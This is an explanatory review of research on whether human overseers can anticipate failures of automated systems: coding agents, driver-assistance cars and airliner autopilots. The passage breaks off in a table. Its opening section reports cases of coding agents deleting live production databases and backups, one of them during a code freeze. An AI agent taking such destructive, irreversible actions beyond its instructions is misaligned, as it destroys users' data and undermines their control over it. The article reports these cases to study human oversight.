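# Can Human Overseers Learn to Anticipate AI Failures Before They Occur?

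## What does it mean to anticipate a failure rather than detect one?

An overseer is a person who watches an automated system do a task and can intervene. Drivers oversee cars that steer and brake for themselves, pilots oversee autopilots, and control-room operators oversee chemical plants and power stations. More recently, people have begun to oversee language models, which are AI systems that produce text, and agents, which are language models that can use software tools to edit files and run programs.

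An overseer detects a failure by noticing that it has begun or already happened, and anticipates one by judging that it is likely before it happens. Anticipation is harder, but for some systems only anticipation helps, because the damage is complete before anyone can react.

### One mistake on a timeline

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clear old records out of a test database, a practice copy that no customer depends on. The agent misreads the instruction as covering the company's customer records in general. It wrongly edits the live service's settings file and later runs a clean-up script that deletes real data.

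| Time | Event | What the developer could judge | Lead time before the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The developer gives the instruction | Anticipation, from past experience that this agent confuses test and live copies | 30 minutes |
| 10:02 | The agent writes a plan that omits the word "test" | Detection of the misreading; anticipation of the wrong edit and the deletion | 28 minutes |
| 10:10 | The agent edits the live settings file | Detection of the wrong edit; anticipation of the deletion | 20 minutes |
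| 10:30 | The script starts to delete records | Detection | None |
| 10:31 | Customers report errors | Detection, late | None |

A developer who spots the wrong edit at 10:10 has detected one failure. If she also sees that it will lead to the deletion, she has anticipated another. A claim that somebody anticipated "the failure" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which one. Lead time, the interval between a person's warning and the failure, also depends on which failure is meant, because the developer's warning comes twenty minutes before the deletion but after the edit.

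Diagnosis means working out why something went wrong, and recovery means fixing it. Neither has a fixed place on the timeline. If the developer diagnoses the misreading at 10:12, they can recover by changing one file back, but if they diagnose it at 10:31, they have to restore a database from a backup, if one exists.

Real deletions can be as fast as the one in the table. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to erase the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The trouble began in a test environment, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, but an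 explanation that a model writes after the event is weak evidence of what caused its action. Jeremy Crane, the founder, emphasized the surrounding systems more, because his cloud provider let a single call wipe a storage volume without confirmation and the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

Another reported case, in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, left slightly more time to intervene. At a steady pace, that is about 470 files a second, so an overseer who noticed at once and took thirty seconds to stop the agent would still have lost about 14,000.

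In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) considered failures in industrial plants that unfold within seconds and without warning. She concluded that only a reliable automatic response can handle them, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Earlier warnings leave more time but rest on less evidence. At 10:00 the developer has only the agent's track record to go on, and if she objects on that basis, she will object to many tasks that would have gone well. By 10:10 she has close to proof. The lead time a person needs depends on what they must do with it. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a thesis on automated driving, cites a review in which drivers needed 2 to 3.5 seconds to respond to an alert telling them to take the wheel. Pausing an agent may take no longer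 than that, but finding out whether a pause is justified can take many minutes of reading.

### Which failures give advance notice

A system-limit failure happens in conditions the system was not built to handle, and visible cues can warn of it. A malfunction comes from an internal fault, without any outside warning. The distinction comes from research on cars. DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez (2020), in *Driver Takeover Performance and Monitoring Behavior with Driving Automation*, argued that researchers should not compare studies of driver takeover without checking which kind of failure each study used. Hopkins calls system-limit failures predictable and gives bad weather, a stationary car in the lane and an approaching intersection as examples. Hopkins calls malfunctions unpredictable. An example is a car that accelerates because of a software error.

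Drivers also need to understand the automation to interpret these cues. Hopkins defines anticipatory information as what a driver can observe combined with what the driver knows about the automation. A driver who does not know that the steering system relies on lane markings will not recognize faded ones as a warning. In *Driver Gaze Behaviour Before Predictable and Unpredictable Automation Failures*, DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez (2019) reasoned that a failure that should be predictable becomes unpredictable if the driver does not fully understand the system's limits.

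A Tesla hit a barrier in a fatal crash in California in March 2018. Photographs showed a faded marking where an exit lane split from the road, and the car had probably followed the marking that was still visible. Hopkins reports that other Tesla owners later reproduced the behavior on video, and that each of them took over safely because they knew what to expect. Those owners were waiting for the error, which is far easier than catching it in ordinary driving, and people whose attempts went badly may not have posted them. Still, the same kind of road cue was present in both situations, and the later drivers knew enough to use it.

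The two kinds of failure can therefore be hard to tell apart. Hopkins describes a weakness of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. When another car cuts in, the system may speed up until it detects the new car. Although the event is plainly visible and researchers have documented it, Hopkins classes it as unpredictable because drivers expect the system to recognize every car ahead. A driver who had learned about the weakness could reasonably class it as predictable.

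For a true malfunction, the overseer has nothing outside the system that distinguishes the bad case from the good ones. The overseer can only use the base rate, the share of all cases in which the system fails. If an agent corrupts a file in one task out of 200, and nothing observable distinguishes that task in advance, the best possible forecast is 0.5% for every task. Such forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur, but they don't help the overseer choose which task to stop.

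Overseers can take precautions against a kind of failure without knowing which session will go wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a "code freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Anyone who read about that case had reason, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, to keep backups where an agent could not reach them.

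A silent failure is one that the system does not report. Both system-limit failures and malfunctions can be silent. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that worries car designers, in which the automation keeps driving with a wrong internal picture of the road and does not alert the driver to take over. A silent failure can still be predictable. Some of the hazards in the paper's simulator were pedestrians whom the driver could not see at first, but a parked car or an advertising board, visible from 60 or 70 meters away, hinted that someone might step out. An alert driver could have been ready even though the automation gave no alarm.

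Bainbridge pointed out that automation can also "camouflage" a growing fault by continually correcting for it, so that the readings look normal until the process is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" instead.

These categories fit language models only loosely. The manufacturer of a cruise control can list the conditions in which drivers should not use it, but nobody has a complete list of the requests that a language model will mishandle. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), a successor to *Ironies of Automation*, counts the opaqueness of AI's limitations among the new difficulties for people who work with it. The nearest equivalent to a known limit is a failure pattern, a describable kind of case in which a system makes errors unusually often. One example is the confusion between test and live databases that the developer believes her agent is prone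 to. If failure patterns exist and people can learn them, overseers can anticipate failures case by case. Otherwise they have only base rates and whatever signals the model provides.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

An overseer who either warns or stays quiet can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A warning is a hit if a failure follows and a false alarm if none does. Silence before a failure is a miss. The fourth outcome, silence before a task that goes well, is by far the most common with a reliable system and the easiest to forget.

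Suppose an AI system will fail on 10 of 1,000 tasks. A fairly good overseer warns before 8 of the 10 failures, but also warns about one in ten of the 990 tasks that will succeed. That makes 8 hits and 99 false alarms, so only about one warning in thirteen is correct. If the same overseer watches a worse system that fails on 200 of 1,000 tasks, the same hit and false alarm rates produce 160 hits and 80 false alarms, so two warnings in three are correct. The overseer is equally skilled in both cases, but colleagues would probably trust the warnings about the second system and start ignoring those about the first.

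Simple accuracy is also a poor guide. If 10 of 1,000 tasks fail, an overseer who never warns is right 99% of the time. In real work, an overseer who stops the agent usually never learns whether it would have failed, so a successful rescue and a false alarm can look the same afterwards.

### What an overseer has to know

A mental model is a person's working beliefs about what a system does and when it does it badly. It is long-term knowledge that can be wrong or out of date. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening now. In 1995, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future.

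In the coding example, the developer perceives that a file path in the agent's plan contains the word "live". She understands that this file controls the database that customers use. She projects that the clean-up script will delete their records when it runs. Anticipation happens at the third level, projection, and depends on the other two. She will not foresee the deletion if she skims past the path, however much she knows about databases, or if she reads it closely but doesn't know what the file controls.

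An overseer has to project what the machine will do as well as what will happen around it. A driver can foresee that the lane markings will run out at the roadworks ahead and still be surprised when the car drifts, because foreseeing the drift takes a mental model of how the car steers itself.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper explains why the people in charge of automated systems may be badly placed to acquire this knowledge. She argues that designers see human operators as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, plus the duty of watching the rest. They must still make rare and difficult interventions, but without the routine work that used to give them practice.

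Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge held that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked, and that classroom theory mostly does not stick without practical exercises. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also tend to intervene when something unusual is happening, which is when they need more skill than average.

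Operators also rely on their sense of the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In that time they made predictions and decisions that would be useful later, and somebody who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has none of these. Later researchers named the general difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem. People whom automation has removed from direct control tend to lose skill and lose track of the system's state, and they respond more slowly or less well when it fails.

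Watching more closely doesn't help much. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms help, but someone must notice when an alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the person cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

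The paper draws on other people's studies to make an argument about industrial processes and flight decks, and some parts of it apply to coding agents better than others. The vigilance finding is about displays on which little happens, whereas an agent's transcript (the record of its messages, written reasoning and actions) may contain far more than anyone can read. An agent is also easier to stop than an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge regarded systems that can be shut down simply and cheaply as the straightforward case, and most coding tasks can wait while somebody checks. But the overseer still has to know when to stop the agent, and Bainbridge's point about feedback fully applies here, because if failures are rare, a person has few chances to learn to expect them.

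### Predicting an action, predicting an error and deciding to intervene

Anticipating a failure is different from predicting what a system will do next. The developer may know that the agent is about to run the clean-up script without knowing that the script now points at live data. Conversely, she may be confident that an agent will get a long calculation wrong without being able to predict its answer.

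The displays that Wang and colleagues tested illustrate the difference. One drew the car's planned path on the driver's view of the road. This showed what the car would do next, but the driver could predict an error only by noticing that the path ran through a pedestrian. Another display put boxes around the objects the system had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was a hint that the car might not brake.

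Deciding to intervene is different again, because it depends on the consequences of failing and of intervening as well as the probability of failure. A 2% chance of destroying data worth $50,000 is an expected loss of $1,000, which easily justifies a ten-minute check. A 60% chance of a badly formatted date in a draft may not justify any action. Two overseers with the same forecast can therefore reasonably act differently.

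Studies often measure one of these abilities and draw conclusions about another. DeGuzman and her colleagues timed how soon drivers put their hands on the wheel and took control, but a driver could have taken over early by foreseeing the failure, by reacting quickly once it began, or simply by being cautious. Experiments with language models have the same ambiguity. Asking people what answer a model will give tests whether they can predict its behavior, while asking whether the answer will be correct tests whether they can predict its errors. Whether people accept the answer depends both on how likely they think it is to be correct and on how bad they think a mistake would be.

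## Can drivers tell when a car's automation is about to fail?

Driving provides some of the most direct evidence on anticipation because researchers can make a simulated car's automation fail at a chosen spot and record what the driver was doing in the seconds before. Most of the experiments use Level 2 automation, in which the car controls its speed and steering while the driver supervises. Some drivers prepare for a failure when they know the cue for it, but few take control before it begins. Telling drivers about the system's limits doesn't reliably make them expect it to reach those limits.

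### When the road gives a cue

DeGuzman and colleagues ran the most direct test. They recruited people who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, which steers the car to keep it in its lane, and taught them to recognize the conditions in which the automation would fail. The drivers then supervised a simulated car on a rural highway and could play a word-matching game on a touch screen whenever they liked. The simulation included a system-limit failure, in which the lane markings broke off at an intersection and the car veered into the right-turn lane, and a malfunction, in which the car veered off the road.

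The researchers recorded each driver's gaze from 30 seconds before the failure until the driver took control. The share of time drivers spent looking at the game was 12.7% lower before the system-limit failure than before the malfunction, and the share spent looking at the road was 11.2% higher. They also put their hands on the wheel 0.62 seconds sooner and took control 0.51 seconds sooner. At the road's speed limit of 50 mph, a car travels about 11 meters in half a second. These results come from 18 drivers. An earlier analysis of 16, which DeGuzman and colleagues presented in 2019, gave almost identical times.

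A driver can react half a second faster and still act only after the car has started to veer. Hopkins, whose thesis covers a larger set of these simulator drives, counted how many drivers acted before the failure began.

| Drivers | Hands on wheel before system-limit failure | Took control before system-limit failure | Hands on wheel before malfunction | Took control before malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
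| First group, no alert | 21% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Second group, no alert | 47% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| First group, alert six seconds ahead | 95% | 37% | 100% | 41% |

Drivers had no advance sign of the malfunctions, so the 6% and 0% recorded without an alert show how often they happened to have their hands on the wheel anyway. The higher rates for the system-limit failure, 21% and 47%, are good evidence that some drivers saw it coming. Both figures are rough, and much of the gap between them is probably chance, since the two groups differed only in which warning display they used on other drives.

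Drivers who clearly expected trouble still tended to wait before taking over. With the alert, nearly everyone reached for the wheel, but only about four in ten took control before the failure. The researchers had asked them to use the automation as much as possible and disengage it when necessary, which gave them a reason to wait. Takeover times therefore understate how many people anticipated the failure, and hand movements are probably a better measure.

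Drivers who waited had rougher recoveries, as measured by the car's peak acceleration after the takeover. Hopkins found that this peak was 0.84 meters per second squared lower when drivers already had their hands on the wheel and 1.42 lower when they had already taken control.

DeGuzman and Donmez (2020), in *Automated Vehicles*, describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Dogan and colleagues. The experimenters told drivers that the cruise control would fail above 50 km/h. Drivers looked at the speedometer more as they approached that speed, but they took over no faster than when the system failed without notice at 30 km/h.

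Failures were easier to anticipate in the simulator than they would be on an ordinary commute. Each drive lasted about six minutes and every drive contained failures, so drivers had good reason to expect more. Drivers also have to pay attention at intersections whether or not the automation can handle them, so some of the extra looking may have been unrelated to the car's limits.

### Reading the traffic and reading the car

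*Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles* (He, DeGuzman and Donmez) compared 16 experienced drivers with 16 novices in a simulator and gave half of each group a touch-screen game to play. The experienced drivers had held a full license for more than eight years and had driven over 20,000 km in the past year. Of the 32 participants, 26 had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, so their experience was mostly of ordinary driving.

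Each person completed four drives, each leading to an event that an alert driver could foresee. In one, the driver's car followed a line of four vehicles toward a slow tractor on a bend. The tractor, the shrinking gaps and the brake lights further up the line were cues, and the event began when the car directly ahead braked. In another, a car in the next lane closed in on a slow truck and was likely to pull out.

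Raters watched the videos without knowing how experienced each driver was. They looked for anticipatory actions, such as braking or lowering the set speed before the event, and for preparations, such as moving a foot to the pedal or hovering a finger over the button that switches off the automation. They found 25 actions and 13 preparations in 128 drives, and 11 of the 32 drivers never did either.

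Experienced drivers had 2.9 times novices' odds of showing one of these behaviors (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 7.3). The game cut the odds by about two-thirds and delayed drivers' first look at the cues by 2.7 seconds. But experienced drivers did not spend significantly more time looking at the cues than novices, and He and colleagues suggest that the experienced drivers were better at interpreting what they saw.

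That interpretation is plausible but uncertain. The experienced drivers spent about 8 percentage points more of the time looking at the cues, with a confidence interval from 1 point less to 16 points more, so the study was too small to rule out a sizeable difference in looking. The experienced group also reported less complacency about everyday automated devices, so they may simply have been warier. When the researchers counted only actions, not preparations, they found no significant effect of experience.

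The cruise control could handle every one of these events, slowing the car safely if the driver did nothing. The study therefore measured whether people anticipate traffic, and its main drives contained no automation failures. A driver who braked early for the tractor was raising a false alarm about the car, though a reasonable one, because the researchers had shown everyone a cruise-control failure in practice and had not said what the system could handle in the main drives. A driver who foresaw the braking and correctly trusted the car to deal with it would have looked the same as one who noticed nothing. Hazard prediction tests avoid that ambiguity by stopping a video and having people predict what will happen next.

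Automation seems to weaken even this kind of anticipation. In a simulator study by Merat and Jamson, cited by He and colleagues, a traffic light ahead turned from amber to red. People driving for themselves braked before the car in front did, while people supervising automation braked after it. More recently, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reported that drivers made their first relevant maneuver significantly later, and with less time left before a collision, when the car was driving than when they were. Most drivers in manual control acted ahead of the hazard.

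### Eyes on the obstacle

A driver can see a hazard ahead and still not act to prevent a collision, as a Volvo experiment shows. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers who faced this situation, 21 (28%) crashed, all while looking at the object.

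*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), which reanalyzed the same 76 drives, reports that the researchers had warned the drivers about the system's limits, 16 of them through written instructions and the other 60 through classroom training. Both gave examples of situations that would need the driver to intervene, including objects in the lane. By the usual definition, this was a system-limit failure with a cue.

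Drivers also had time to think. The object first became visible over a crest about 11 seconds before impact, disappeared behind the lead vehicle at about 8 seconds, and reappeared at about 3 seconds. The stationary car was a balloon. The test car did not brake or give a warning. Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

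Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch, meaning that the automation does not do what the driver predicted. In an analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They saw the object, and many presumably understood that the car was heading for it, but they wrongly predicted that in the next few seconds the car would brake or steer around it.

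The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, for those required to hold the wheel, their hands on it. Yet 9 of the 30 drivers with that requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. This suggests that poor attention and idle hands were not the whole problem.

Trust was much more closely linked to crashing. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 46 drivers said after the event that they had highly trusted the automation to handle the situation, and 21 of them had crashed. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed. Both groups visibly reacted to the object about seven and a half seconds before reaching it. The low-trust drivers began to steer a median of 1.9 seconds before the object and the high-trust drivers a median of 1.1 seconds before, so the high-trust drivers' delay arose between noticing the object and acting.

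These ratings may be unreliable, because drivers gave them after they knew the outcome. Someone who has just driven into a balloon car may explain the crash by saying they trusted the system. Attention also mattered. Another analysis of the experiment found that 70% of the people who crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road ahead during the previous half hour. They were looking at the right place by the end, but perhaps too late to work out what the car would do.

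Pipkorn and colleagues offer a possible explanation. As a car approaches an object, the object's image grows on the driver's retina, and in manual driving this growth prompts the driver to brake. A driver who expects the automation to brake also expects the image to grow at first, so the growth does not seem like a problem. By the time it exceeds what the driver expected, little time remains. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues had found a similar delay. When adaptive cruise control failed silently, its users braked later than users of simple cruise control, which never brakes for the car ahead. The Volvo experiment fits this explanation but did not test it directly.

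Drivers in both the Toronto simulator and the Volvo experiment had learned the limits of the system. The Toronto drivers met failures in every short drive, while the Volvo drivers had just watched half an hour of faultless performance, which gave them reason to think the car could cope despite what they had been taught. The experiments differed in too many ways to isolate one cause for the different results. DeGuzman and Donmez conclude from their own results that efforts should focus on improving drivers' understanding of the systems. The Volvo result suggests that this understanding has to be strong enough for drivers to keep relying on it after a long period without failures.

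### When there is no cue at all

When a car's automation fails silently and nothing outside the car signals the failure, the driver can only be ready to catch it. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) measured how well people do this under nearly ideal conditions. Twenty staff and students each supervised 192 simulated drives of 15 seconds around a bend at about 18 mph. Partway through each drive, the steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift. The worst errors would have taken the car off the road in just over two seconds, and the mildest in nearly twenty.

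The car left the road in only 0.25% of trials. But when a failure was gentler and drivers had more time to respond, they used most of it. For each additional second before the car would leave the road, they took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond, so their safety margin grew by only 0.36 seconds. Listening for target letters in a stream of speech reduced the margin by roughly 0.1 seconds.

Individual drivers were also inconsistent. About 61% of the variation in safety margins came from differences among the same driver's responses, and about 35% came from differences between drivers. Selecting the best overseers would therefore leave most of the variation in place, at least for this task.

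Mole and colleagues then used their statistical model to estimate what would happen on real roads. If a car stopped turning on a bend and would leave its lane in two seconds, the model predicted that 1.3% of undistracted drivers' attempts to recover would fail, rising to 4.4% with the listening task. The researchers regard these figures as a best case, because their participants knew that a failure was coming in every trial. Studies of planned handovers suggest that surprise delays drivers' responses by about one second. With this delay added, the model predicted that the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures on a typical rural bend or motorway curve.

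That last figure is extrapolated from a slow, empty, simulated road, so it should not be read as a crash rate, but it gives a sense of how much general readiness helps. The participants could not anticipate when the automation would fail, but they stayed ready because they knew that it would. A driver whose car has steered correctly for months does not have that knowledge.

### Taking over early on real roads

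Owners who use these systems every day seem to step in early. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined 18,928 cases in which drivers disengaged Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In about 90% of the cases they classed as "tricky situations", the driver acted in anticipation of the problem.

This result can't be compared directly with the much worse simulator results, because the researchers drew their cases from disengagements, which left out every case where the driver failed to intervene. Suppose owners meet 200 tricky situations. They step in early in 90, react late in 10, and let the car carry on in the other 100. Counting only the disengagements would suggest that drivers anticipated 90% of tricky situations, when the true figure is 45%. The car would have handled some of the other 100 well and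 some badly, but the study didn't count the failures that drivers missed. The drivers were also volunteers who owned the cars, and they may have been more interested than most people in how the system behaved.

Interviews with 103 Tesla users help explain why drivers take over early (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023, *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*). Most of the users had access to FSD Beta, a test version of software for driving on ordinary streets as well as highways. One of the main reasons they gave for disengaging the automation was that they expected it to fail. They also named bad weather, missing lane markings, construction, merging lanes and left turns across oncoming traffic, all of which a driver can usually anticipate.

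One driver described watching the car wait for a gap in oncoming traffic and wondering whether it would accelerate hard enough to get through. "Sometimes I'm just not willing to find out," the driver said. Other drivers admitted the car would probably have managed. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary, so the drivers' hit rate and false alarm rate are both unknown.

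An owner who disengages the automation before every left turn is following a good policy, even if the car would complete most of those turns, because taking the wheel for a few seconds takes little effort. But following this policy is not evidence that the owner can tell which turns the car would fail to complete.

*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024), a later analysis of the same interviews, counted 138 mentions of actual or anticipated failure as a reason for switching the automation off. A program produced the count by searching for pairs of key terms close together, so the count measures how often the subject came up. It also combines failures that drivers foresaw with failures that had already begun. The interviewees came from online Tesla communities; 91% were men and 30% were engineers.

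The software they described also failed often. Several said they had to intervene at least every few minutes, or about every kilometer. Drivers who see failures that often have many chances to learn from them and good reason to stay alert. Drivers using a highly reliable system, like the one in the Volvo experiment, have few such chances and less reason to stay alert.

### Months of use

Owning a car with these systems does not guarantee that a driver understands them accurately. DeGuzman and Donmez surveyed 88 owners and 224 people who had no experience with the technology. In their preliminary results, 66% of each group knew that lane keeping has difficulty with faded or missing markings. Owners were more likely than non-owners to believe that it has no difficulty on city streets (70% against 58%) and that it works when there is glare toward the driver (59% against 46%). About half of each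 group thought that adaptive cruise control has no trouble approaching a stopped vehicle. Cars differ, so a few owners may have been right about their own, and the survey did not follow anyone over time. Still, the results give little support to the idea that people learn a system's limits simply by using it.

This may be partly because many owners see few failures. DeGuzman and Donmez cite a survey in which 62% of Autopilot users had experienced at least one unexpected or unusual event, so 38% reported none.

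Long use also changes how closely people watch. Nordhoff cites research in which drivers of Level 2 cars did more secondary tasks over time, according to both self-reports and objective measures. The drivers also said that they trusted the automation more and, despite doing more secondary tasks, focused more on the road. Distraction and trust both affect whether a driver is ready, but neither measures whether the driver has become better at predicting failures. Testing that would require collecting predictions from the same drivers after one month and again after twelve, including on occasions when the automation worked properly.

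The Tesla interviews suggest that experienced users' knowledge is quite specific. Some used FSD Beta freely on roads they knew and switched it off in unfamiliar cities because they had not seen how it behaved there. Software updates could also make this knowledge outdated. One owner tried each update on the same stretches of road. If the car repeatedly did something very bad on one of them, the owner avoided using FSD Beta there until the next update.

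## Can pilots predict what the flight automation will do next?

Airline pilots train far longer than drivers do, and their automation follows fixed, documented rules, so if overseers can learn to anticipate automation anywhere, the cockpit is a likely place. Researchers have also asked pilots directly what they expect the system to do, whereas most of the driving studies had to infer expectations from what drivers did with their hands and eyes. But many pilots who handled routine tasks well could not say what the automation would do next.

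### Modes that change without a command

A mode is the rule an autopilot is following at a given moment. In vertical speed mode, for example, it holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. In level change mode, it holds a chosen airspeed on the way to a new altitude. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, steering and height, according to Boeing researchers quoted in Rosenkrans's *Autoflight Audit* (2008). Pilots read the active modes from abbreviations on the main flight display.

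Pilots select many modes themselves, but the automation also changes modes without a command, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or to keep the airspeed safe. If a pilot in vertical speed mode sets too steep a climb on a Boeing 737, the system switches to level change mode to protect the airspeed. A green box briefly highlights each change on the display, but the Boeing researchers found that pilots did not detect 30 to 40% of changes.

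The same action can also have different effects at different moments. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes how this contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. In that phase, doing so triggers open descent, a mode in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot ignores any altitude limits already programmed. The crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

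An automation surprise happens when the automation does something the crew did not expect. Some surprises come from faulty sensors, but often nothing is broken and the aircraft is in a situation its designers planned for. In those cases, the automation follows its rules, but the result is wrong for the flight. To anticipate such a surprise, a pilot has to know the rule and notice that its conditions are about to be met.

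### Asking pilots what comes next

Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated 737 from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which took about an hour. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerized cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training on it. The researchers designed the flight to expose likely gaps in pilots' knowledge that they had already identified. They asked the pilots about the automation during quiet phases, without stopping the simulation. When the aircraft was about to do something new, such as level off, they asked which mode indications the pilot expected to see.

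These questions measure prediction separately from action, because each answer is a forecast that researchers can check. But a question about the next indication alerts the pilot that a change is coming, so the scores may overstate how often pilots think ahead unprompted. The scores may also understate practical knowledge, because a pilot can know that the engines are about to speed up without remembering the abbreviation for it.

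The pilots had particular trouble predicting what the automation would do during the takeoff roll. The automatic throttle first pushes the engines to takeoff thrust, and the display shows "N1". At 64 knots the display changes to "THR HOLD", which means the pilot can now move the throttles by hand. Five of the 20 pilots predicted both indications, 12 predicted one and three predicted neither. Only one pilot gave the full sequence of indications.

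The same rule matters if the pilot has to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots left out disconnecting the throttle when they described the procedure. Of the four who included it, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

The pilots did much better on routine tasks. Fewer than six had any difficulty changing the route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an instrument approach. An airline that judged its pilots on these tasks would learn little about how well they could predict the automation.

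Experience helped with some predictions. Sarter and Woods directly tested whether pilots could foresee a mode change that nobody had commanded by asking what would happen if the pilot set too steep a climb in vertical speed mode. None of the six trainees knew, but nine of the 14 experienced pilots did. But the researchers saw major differences between the groups on only two other tasks, neither of which involved the takeoff indications. With six trainees, they could easily have missed smaller differences.

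Pilots were also slow to detect changes they had not expected. The researchers cut the glideslope, a radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and its indications vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) reports another simulator experiment, in which the researchers triggered vertical speed mode during an approach, making the aircraft descend too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path.

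Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots also overestimated how well they understood the system. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can operate the system using a few familiar methods, so they may rarely meet situations that would reveal a mistaken belief. This evidence of overconfidence is indirect, because the researchers compared the pilots' performance with answers from earlier surveys rather than asking the pilots how sure they were of each prediction.

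### What 18 months of flying teaches

Edwin Hutchins and Barbara Holder followed 15 pilots at a large US airline as they learned to fly the Airbus A320. They interviewed all 15 at the start of training, 14 after a few months of passenger flights, 13 after about a year and seven after about 18 months. The pilots described the last flight on which they had been at the controls, and for about half of the interviews a researcher also observed from the cockpit's spare seat.

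*Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight* (Hutchins, 2007) reports that the pilots it studied first mastered "selected" modes, in which the pilot directly sets a target such as a heading. They took longer to master "managed" modes, in which the flight computer takes its targets from a stored plan. The hardest was managed descent, for which the computer plans a path that meets every altitude restriction and lets the aircraft keep to its planned speeds with the engines at idle. The pilots still had not fully grasped this mode after 18 months.

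The project slide *After 18 months in service* reports that pilots knew when to expect the automation to work well and when to expect problems, but that they still lacked a clear and complete account of how the system behaves.

The usual advice is that pilots can learn to predict the automation by understanding how it works. A 2014 guide from the Flight Safety Foundation, quoted in Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship* (2020), argues that a pilot with an accurate mental model can learn to predict what the aircraft will do next in each mode. It attributes poor understanding partly to training that emphasizes pressing the right buttons. The guide may be right, but Hutchins and Holder's finding suggests that people can anticipate some problems with less understanding. A pilot who can't work out the path the computer is following might still learn that managed descents tend to go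 wrong when air traffic control shortens the route, which would be reason enough to watch more closely.

The evidence for this is weak, because nobody checked the pilots' expectations against what happened on their flights. The finding rests on interviews, and only seven of the 15 pilots took part in the last round. If the pilots who struggled were more likely to drop out, those seven would make the group look better than it was. Hutchins also analyzed how often 22 terms appeared in 336,000 words of interviews and which words occurred with them. That analysis shows how the pilots' ideas changed, but not whether the descents that worried them went any worse than the others. Some pilots may simply have been wary of every managed descent, like the Tesla owners who switch off the automation before every left turn.

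The experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator had learned when to program the flight computer and when to use a simpler mode. When they had to join a new course at low altitude, 13 of the 14 chose a simple mode, while five of the six trainees chose to program the computer. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 11 of the experienced pilots programmed the computer, explaining that they had enough time, while five of the trainees used the simpler mode. The experienced pilots' reasons had more to do with workload than with errors by the automation, so this only partly supports Hutchins and Holder's finding.

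### Explaining a surprise

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which automation that was working properly had surprised a crew. The researchers could use 178 of the questionnaires. Each pilot explained a takeoff event and two of four other events.

| What surprised the crew | Why it happened | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
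|---|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft flew through the radio course leading to the runway | The autopilot could not bank steeply enough to join the course in time | 83% |
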